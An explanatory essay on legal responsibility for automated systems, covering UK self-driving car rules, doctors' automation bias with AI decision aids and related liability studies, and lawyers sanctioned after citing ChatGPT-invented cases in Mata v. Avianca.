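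Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the carmaker, a software developer or a joint venture. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulator decides whether the car broke a traffic law by considering whether a human driver who did the same thing would have broken it, assuming that nothing could be proved about the driver's state of mind, so it does not have to establish what the software intended.

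### The person in the seat

A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits where she could drive while the car drives itself. She commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The car can end this immunity with a transition demand, a timed request to take over. The demand must be one she can perceive, even if she is deaf, and must give her enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely until the time runs out, then signal that it has, and deal safely with the situation if she has not responded.

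| What happens | Can a court convict the user-in-charge? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | No |
| The car hits a cyclist after issuing a transition demand, but before the time runs out | No |
| The time runs out, she has not taken over, and the car breaks a traffic law | Yes, unless this happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |
| She takes over and crashes because of something the car did beforehand | No, unless her own driving since then was also a cause and was below the careful and competent standard |
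| She tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to | Yes |
| She turns the feature on although the car is obviously in a dangerous state | Yes |

Most of these rules fit the knowledge and control conditions well. The last one, for example, depends on what would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when she turned the feature on and could still have decided not to.

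For other purposes the user-in-charge counts as the driver, so she must still be licensed and sober. She must also arrange insurance and check the car's load, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles*. She remains responsible for paying tolls and for where she leaves the car parked. The Law Commissions recommended making it an offence, at least at first, for her to sleep, use a handheld phone or watch a screen that does not cut out when a transition demand begins.

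Anyone who claims the user-in-charge's immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in general, that no transition period had run out. She will usually need the car's data to do that. When the Law Commissions reported, international rules for motorway lane-keeping systems required a recorder to log when the system went on or off and when it issued a transition demand, but not where the car was. The Commissions recommended adding the location. They also warned that early systems might fail to record a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

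### Why she does not have to watch the road

The Law Commissions rejected the option of letting cars drive themselves while still requiring the person inside to monitor them. Their main reason was that people are bad at this, as the monitoring experiments also show. People whose attention has left the road can do little about an imminent collision. The Commissions concluded that it would be wrong to tell people they may look away and then hold them accountable for what they fail to notice.

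The Law Commissions distinguished monitoring from being receptive to a signal. People can notice a telephone ringing without listening for it, so it is reasonable to expect someone reading in a self-driving car to respond to a clear alarm. It is much less reasonable to expect them to notice a hazard that the car has missed.

Several proposals would have left the user with a small duty to stay alert to some events. The SAE, an engineering body whose levels of automation the industry uses, expects the user of some self-driving systems to respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre. The Commissions thought this was too much to expect. Even drivers who are paying attention often panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts, and 612 people died in American crashes involving burst tyres in 2019. French law requires the user to give way to emergency vehicles, but a user who is deaf or playing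 loud music may not hear the siren.

The Commissions worried that such lists would cover what the car cannot do, instead of what a person can reasonably be expected to do. A maker could then blame users for faults in its own system, putting those users in Elish's moral crumple zone. The Commissions also wanted to reward companies for building cars that are safe without supervision. If companies could sell a car that needs watching as self-driving, they would have less reason to build one that doesn't need it.

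They did accept one of the industry's examples, that the user-in-charge should react to a small fire inside the car even if the car has issued no demand. But dealing with a fire is not part of driving, so this exception does not weaken the principle.

### What is in force

The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, listed the provisions on authorisation and immunity as not yet in force. Two amendments, on tampering with vehicles and on fitting unsuitable parts, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government expects to implement the rest in the second half of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the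 safety principles before the minister can authorise any car.

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London's first self-driving taxi service on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that they used the older licensing system for private hire cars instead of the new permits. Each car therefore has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives. The driver must stay ready to intervene, which the Law Commissions thought people do badly.

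### Germany's "obvious circumstances"

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away while an automated system drives. They must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or "ready to perceive". They have to take over when the car prompts them, as in Britain, but also when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. The Law Commissions found it unclear which circumstances would count as obvious. During the German debate, people suggested important road signs and bad weather as examples, but a driver who is reading may well miss a sign.

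The German rule is most attractive when the driver notices the danger. Suppose she looks up from her book, sees a flooded road ahead in plenty of time to brake, and goes back to reading. She can foresee the harm and prevent it, so she deserves some blame. German law can hold her responsible, but the British immunity would protect her unless a transition demand had already run out.

The rule is harder to defend when the driver does not notice the flood. After a crash, the flood will seem obvious, and she will have to explain why she missed it when the law allowed her to look away. British courts will not have to settle that argument. The British rule excuses a few people who deserve blame, but it lets everyone know in advance what they have to do. Punishing only drivers who can be shown to have seen the danger would be a fair compromise, but prosecutors could seldom prove it.

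### How long it takes to take over

The British rule is fair only if the transition period is long enough. International rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways set a minimum of ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 1,000 feet. A review for the Department for Transport found that some researchers consider ten seconds adequate, but that no single figure is accepted. The Law Commissions therefore declined to specify a period and left companies to justify their own when they apply for authorisation.

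Experiments show why it is difficult to choose a single warning time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were usually slower if they had been reading. People might respond faster in an emergency, but a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet understand the traffic around her. Some respondents to the Commissions doubted that drivers could safely take over on the move without far more than ten seconds' warning, partly because drivers' skills fade when they drive less.

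When setting the takeover period, a regulator should consider the slowest users rather than rely on an average. If the period is long enough for 95 percent of users and the cars issue 1,000 demands to take over, about 50 people will still be unready when they become criminally answerable. The regulator should also consider what the car does when nobody responds. The Commissions expected it at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

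The government has yet to settle these details. In December 2025, the Department for Transport asked for views on transition demands in its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the proposals included setting a minimum interval. The draft safety principles cover only whether the car can drive itself, so they leave out the handover.

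### How many miles prove that a car is safe

It is surprisingly hard to show from test driving that a car rarely kills anyone. Suppose that it fails on any given trip with probability p, and that trips do not affect one another. The chance of n trips without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would happen only 5 percent of the time:

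(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trips without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

By the same reasoning, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes at most one death per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take nearly 14 years to drive that far. If one death occurs along the way, the distance rises to about 474 million miles. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles, so showing that a car merely matches British drivers as a whole would take 600 million miles without a death.

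A good car can also fail this test through bad luck:

| True deaths per 100 million miles | Chance of 300 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 74% |

Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, told the Law Commissions that a human driver has an accident about once in 50,000 hours, by a rough calculation from American statistics. A company could show that its cars do at least as well with 150,000 accident-free hours, which 100 cars could drive in about nine weeks. But a car that avoids minor collisions may still handle rare, deadly situations badly.

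The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but a software update can change it. If a company installs new software every 100 million miles, its 300 million miles without a death are three separate records. Each shows only that one version causes at most three deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers can carry over some of the evidence by running the old and new versions through the same recorded situations. They then have to argue that those situations would have revealed any new fault, which the old mileage cannot prove.

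### Crash data from driverless fleets

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft safety principles, cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected for human drivers. They had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury.

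These large improvements are good evidence that the cars injured fewer people than average drivers did in the places where they operated, but they are weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is several times the human rate. The comparison is also with average drivers, whereas the British standard is a careful and competent driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) says results from American cities may not carry over to London's complex roads.

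Waymo's record cannot show whether a user-in-charge would take over in time, because nobody was in the driving seat. Even a fleet with users in charge could have a low crash rate because its cars seldom issue a transition demand. Suppose they issue one every 10,000 miles. After a million miles without a crash, users have faced only 100 demands. If all 100 went well, the share that goes badly could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing that it is at most 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 successful handovers, or 30 million miles. As the cars improve and issue fewer demands, this would take even longer, and users would get less practice.

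### Is "careful and competent" too vague?

The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results, and because crash figures become available only after the minister has had to decide. The ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and staying within the limits of the car's design.

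Members of the public in workshops for the department gave "careful and competent" moderate support but often found it ambiguous. Two regulators might apply such a phrase differently to the same car. ITS UK, an industry body, nevertheless supports the principles as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), and regulators can make them more precise. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

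The vagueness matters less for the user-in-charge than for the company. Her immunity depends mainly on whether the car was authorised, whether the feature was on and whether her time to respond to a demand to take over had run out. If the minister withdraws the authorisation and she could not reasonably have known, she keeps the immunity. She does not have to judge whether the software drives carefully enough. It is sensible to leave that to the company and the regulator, who, unlike her, can test the car.

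### Harms with nobody to blame

Suppose an authorised car kills a pedestrian because its software misjudges a rare situation. Nobody is convicted, because the user-in-charge is immune and the company tested the car properly and told the regulator everything it knew. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim's family directly, without anyone having to prove fault. The regulator may demand changes or take the car off the road. The new Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of such incidents, but not to establish blame.

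The Law Commissions accepted this result. They wanted regulators to treat bad driving by the car as a safety problem to learn from, though they recognised that the public strongly wants dangerous human drivers punished. Matthias would call the case a responsibility gap. But if everyone did their work properly, convicting the user would only give the public somebody to blame, and the family can receive compensation without a conviction.

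The gap is more troubling if the company was careless. As the Commissions recommended, the Act makes it a crime for a company to hide or misrepresent safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies. These offences do not clearly cover a company that was honest with the regulator but skipped a test it should have run. Prosecutors could still charge the company with corporate manslaughter, but that requires a gross failure in how senior managers ran it. For ordinary carelessness, the main sanctions would be regulatory, such as fines and loss of authorisation, and these depend on the regulator finding out about the skipped test.

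## Doctors who follow or overrule a decision aid

Doctors who use AI tools have no immunity comparable to what Britain plans for people in self-driving cars. A clinical decision aid is anything that helps a doctor decide about a patient, from a warning that two drugs interact to software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan. Because the aid only gives advice, the decision is usually the doctor's in law, even if she had two minutes to make it and her hospital chose the software.

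Malpractice law defines negligence as a departure from the customary standard of care. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) explains that using AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. But a doctor who does use it may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if she rejects a correct one. She can avoid both risks only if she knows which recommendations are wrong.

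A doctor can respond by using AI only to confirm what she has already decided. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports legal scholars' argument that this is the safest course under current law, and that the law therefore encourages doctors to get as little as possible out of the technology. An AI tool that chooses drug doses better than the doctor will sometimes disagree with her, and those are the cases in which it could help.

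NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. To compare the doctors in these claims with their competent colleagues, courts need to know how competent doctors behave when a tool is wrong.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

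In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for assessing breast images. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
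|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. A hospital that looked only at ordinary cases, where the suggestion is right, could not tell which of its radiologists could catch an error. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

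The radiologists also departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. The averages imply that the inexperienced group rated roughly 62 percent of the 40 images correctly and the very experienced group 71 percent, while the suggestions were right for 70 percent. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better to copy the suggestions, even though following them too readily produced most of their worst results. Telling these radiologists to trust the machine less would have been poor advice, because they needed to know when to trust it.

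These percentages cannot be applied to a real clinic. Sánchez points out that no working AI system produced the suggestions, the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how they would have done without one, and some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them.

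*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* had nine readers look at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. With so few readers, this only suggests that experience can sometimes keep a false alarm from misleading readers at all.

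It may protect less well when the AI fails to raise an alarm. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent when they read the same kind of case unaided. When the AI marks nothing, a radiologist has to search the whole image.

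If most moderately experienced radiologists accept wrong advice under these conditions, it is hard to argue that one who did so fell below the standard of her peers. A patient's lawyer could reply that the very experienced group rejected almost half of the wrong suggestions, so the evidence must have been visible on many of the images. Both points are fair. A hospital that gives this sort of tool to an inexperienced radiologist with no senior colleague to consult has chosen an operator who is likely to miss the tool's errors.

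### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives advice in sentences, often with reasons, which a doctor may find more persuasive than a mark on a scan. The best test so far of what happens when such advice is wrong is a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

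Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with errors planted in three of six cases averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. An average over all six cases would understate how much the errors misled doctors, because it includes the three cases without errors.

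All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course did not prevent the effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Such a course gives doctors a general warning that some answers will be wrong, without telling them which. A general warning did little for the volunteers who supervised automated dials.

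ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its quality matters little to this result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would give wrong advice less often, which would help patients, but nothing in the trial suggests that doctors would spot the remaining errors more easily.

Some developers try to make the errors easier to spot by having the model cite its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer of a system called CORA and passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers had not planted any of CORA's errors.

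Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, so CORA clearly helped them overall. How they treated its advice depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
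| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The citations made CORA somewhat more predictable to the doctors than answers alone would have. When most of the doctors who judged a question thought a citation supported CORA's answer, that answer was correct 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise. The doctors therefore had good reason to use the citations to decide when to trust CORA, and those who did were very good at rejecting unsupported errors. But the same habit led them to give up correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer appeared to have support.

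It seems harsh to blame a doctor for one of those 15 mistakes if she had formed her own opinion, read the evidence and followed a signal that is usually right. Blame is easier to justify if she accepted an answer without opening the sources, or if the cited passage plainly did not support CORA's answer. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of citations than it appears from the table, because there were few wrong answers and the doctors were not randomly assigned to see good or bad citations. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think that the passage supported it.

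Doctors can also make mistakes by overruling a model. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. If a court had judged them against the model's answers, many would have looked negligent for ignoring it, yet they had no easy way to tell that its diagnoses were better than theirs.

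### The Epic sepsis model

A tool's general reputation may not show a doctor how far to trust it. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which searches patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody had evaluated it independently. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

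The published figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. Out of those 1,000 patients:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

A doctor who dismissed an alert would have been right seven times out of eight. Among patients without an alert, 44 in 819, or 5.4 percent, had sepsis. The rate among all patients was 6.6 percent, so the absence of an alert gave a doctor almost no reason to relax.

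After a few weeks she would probably notice that many alerts were false, because she would examine those patients and find no sepsis. But she could not have worked out at the bedside how little the absence of an alert meant, because that required counting missed cases across thousands of patients. The hospital had the records to do this, and could have run the model in "silent mode", with its output hidden from doctors, before relying on it. Sánchez recommends this kind of local test for imported tools, since a model that works well on one population may fail on another.

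Suppose a doctor ignores one of the 22 correct alerts and the patient dies. She had received about seven false alerts for each true one, so the cry-wolf effect may explain why she ignored this one, even though it was specific and looks like a clear warning in hindsight. Whether she deserves blame should depend mostly on what she could see in the patient and whether the hospital gave her time to check everyone the system flagged.

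American regulators now treat such alarms more strictly than ordinary reference software. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that lists software as a medical device if it analyses a patient's records to detect sepsis and alert a clinician. This puts the software under FDA oversight and gives the agency a basis for demanding evidence from the maker, but a hospital still needs to find out how the software performs on its own patients.

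### How mock jurors assign blame

Legal scholars have argued that jurors will punish doctors who follow unusual advice from an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a standard or an unusual drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether most doctors, and a reasonable doctor, would have done the same.

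When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose. Giving standard care is normally a doctor's best defence, but that defence became weaker once the AI had recommended something else. The result suggests that following AI advice is less risky for doctors than the scholars thought, and that overruling it is perhaps riskier.

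Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry in radiology, and also tested whether evidence about a tool's reliability changes it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in the chest. The researchers assigned participants at random to five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others the radiologist had used an AI system, which either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the system's error rate. For the brain bleed, the university gives these results:

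| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

In every version of the case, the radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan. The share of jurors who blamed her for it ranged from a third to three-quarters, depending on what they heard about the software.

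Bernstein calls the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI an "AI penalty". Some of that penalty is reasonable. A radiologist whose software has marked a bleed knows where to look, so she meets the knowledge condition more fully than one who had no help. The size of that difference depends on how often the software's marks are false. If seven in eight are false, as with the sepsis alerts, disagreeing with one is usually correct, but if only one in a hundred is, she needs a good reason to disagree. A juror who doesn't know the rate cannot judge her decision, and may assume that the software is always right. Bernstein thinks jurors do assume this, because people often treat AI as "magic". He reports that when jurors knew the AI made mistakes, they were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

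The jurors' response to the other error rate, the false omission rate, is harder to defend. This is the share of a tool's all-clears that are wrong. Learning this rate cut the share of jurors who sided with the patient from half to a third, presumably because it made the mistake seem normal. But the rate could also count against the radiologist, because if she knew that some all-clears are wrong, she had a reason to examine the scan carefully herself.

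An average error rate also doesn't show whether a particular miss was foreseeable. The two imaginary chest-scan readers described earlier have the same false omission rate, 0.55 percent. Jurors who heard that figure would have the same reason to excuse both radiologists, although only the one whose reader misses tumours behind the collarbone could have known where to look. A lawyer who wants to use reliability evidence fairly should therefore ask for error rates in cases like the patient's, and ask what the hospital had told its radiologists about them.

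Radiologists may be able to reduce the penalty by changing how they work. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, reused the brain-bleed case with 282 people. The AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7 percent of participants said he had failed in his duty to the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when he had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

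The additional reading makes it easier to believe that the radiologist used his own judgement. It may also improve that judgement, but not reliably, since Chanda's dermatologists also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's and often still gave it up. The additional reading also takes time, which hospitals generally buy these tools to save. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the research team, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals can use such findings to decide which workflow to impose on their doctors. They risk choosing the one that looks best in court even if another would find more bleeds.

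Like the people in Awad's study of car crashes, these participants read only short descriptions, so the percentages are unlikely to match real verdicts. The differences between versions are more informative because participants were assigned to them at random, so the wording of the story probably caused the differences. In most of the situations researchers have tested, agreeing with the AI seems safer for doctors than disagreeing. This gives them an uncomfortable incentive, because the reader experiments show that they already agree too readily when the AI is wrong.

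### What American regulators require

In 2016 Congress removed some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision instead of replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

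For software to meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that it or its labelling describe in plain language the data behind it and its validation results, including groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. The output should also flag missing patient information. These details would help a doctor predict errors much more than an average accuracy figure would. The guidance gives the example of a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the condition because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced its suggestions or judge whether the results apply to her patients.

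The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. It does not consider software for critical, urgent decisions to meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice and because urgency makes automation bias worse. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and a few test results can avoid the agency's oversight, while one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined "time-critical", so makers of software between these two examples cannot be sure whether the agency will oversee it.

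The guidance is not legally binding and concerns which products the FDA oversees, so it does not decide whether a doctor was negligent. Its reasoning is still useful to her. If the FDA thinks a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation, a court should hesitate before finding that she ought to have checked it.

The guidance is less convincing about what happens when a doctor does have time. CORA gave doctors almost everything they needed for independent review, with sources on the screen and an instruction to assess them. They still gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. They also judged that only 61 percent of the sources supported the answer they accompanied. It is fairer to hold doctors responsible for not reviewing the basis of advice when they are able to, but even a careful review may miss the error.

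A separate federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids the organisations it covers to discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* says the prohibition took effect on 1 May 2025 and covers health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that it applies to paper flowcharts as well as software. A federal court has since struck down parts of the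 wider regulation, but the parts described in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) concern gender identity.

This rule gives the organisation a continuing duty to investigate its tools. This is sensible because a doctor who sees one patient at a time can hardly detect a bias across thousands. Sánchez discusses a well-known example of such a hidden bias, in which a commercial algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. When researchers simulated a version that predicted illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The duty to investigate applies to tools with inputs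 that measure race or another protected characteristic, so a hospital might overlook a tool whose bias comes from predicting costs, although the general prohibition would still apply.

### Should the doctor always answer?

Many people would say that the doctor should be responsible for every decision, whatever the AI recommended. She has a licence, she can examine the patient, and she may know things that aren't in the record. If following the AI were a complete defence, a doctor could protect herself by agreeing with everything it recommended. Responsibility may also make her more careful. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias.

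These are good reasons to leave the decision with the doctor and to expect her to examine the patient, but they don't show that she is to blame whenever the decision turns out badly. Holding her accountable can improve only the checks she can make. She can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, so it is fair to criticise her if she doesn't. But she may have to work through the whole case herself to check a language model's diagnosis that comes with a fluent written argument. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the explanation.

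Holding the doctor responsible for everything would also excuse the hospital for decisions she did not make. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. These benefits give a hospital good reason to adopt the system, but it cannot use the saved time for other work and then expect its radiologists to have read every image as thoroughly as before.

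Relying on AI may weaken the skill a doctor needs to overrule it. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of those done without AI in the three months after. Different patients or some other change over those months might explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, whoever introduced the tool without giving them regular unaided practice is partly responsible for later misses.

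In many emergencies, doctors don't have time to check an opaque tool, and they cannot catch errors that show up only across thousands of patients. But this does not excuse a doctor who ignored what was in front of her. She can see that a sepsis patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure needs attention, whether or not an alert appears, without knowing anything about the software. She can also notice that a model's recommendation contradicts a test result she has just read, even if she doesn't understand how the model works.

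Hospitals can divide the work accordingly. In a brain-scan example from Gaube and colleagues, a front-line radiologist judges individual scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in how the AI performs. If the software begins to miss a certain type of bleed, the safety officer is best placed to notice and warn the front-line radiologist.

A hospital that monitors its doctors by counting how often they overrule the AI will get an ambiguous result. Sánchez warns that a rate near zero may mean that they approve everything unread, or that the tool is accurate and the cases are easy. Sokol's advice is more useful for judging an individual decision. He thinks that doctors should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation besides the fact that the system made it, and should write that reason down. The note would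 let a court see what the doctor knew when she decided, before anyone knew whether she or the software was right. In an emergency she may have no time to write one, and its absence should then count for very little.

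## Lawyers punished for citations that AI invented

Language models sometimes make up court decisions, including judges and quotations, and a lawyer cannot predict when this will happen. Courts still punish lawyers who cite these decisions, which would be unfair if a tool's unpredictability always excused its operator. A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI usually has hours or days to check it, unlike a doctor in an emergency.

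### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that the time limit for suing had passed. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Steven Schwartz, who did the research for Mata's side, had never used ChatGPT before and took it for "a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then typed requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up six decisions. Schwartz had no licence to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading any of the cases it cited.

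Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. When the judge ordered them to produce the decisions, LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on holiday. He and Schwartz then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, started as a claim about a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT only after the judge threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

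Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires anyone who signs a court paper to make a reasonable inquiry first. Because the court had raised the matter itself, it also had to find bad faith, which is more than carelessness. LoDuca had made no inquiry and had lied about his holiday. Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up citations. He had also searched for *Varghese* without finding it, and had kept quiet about that.

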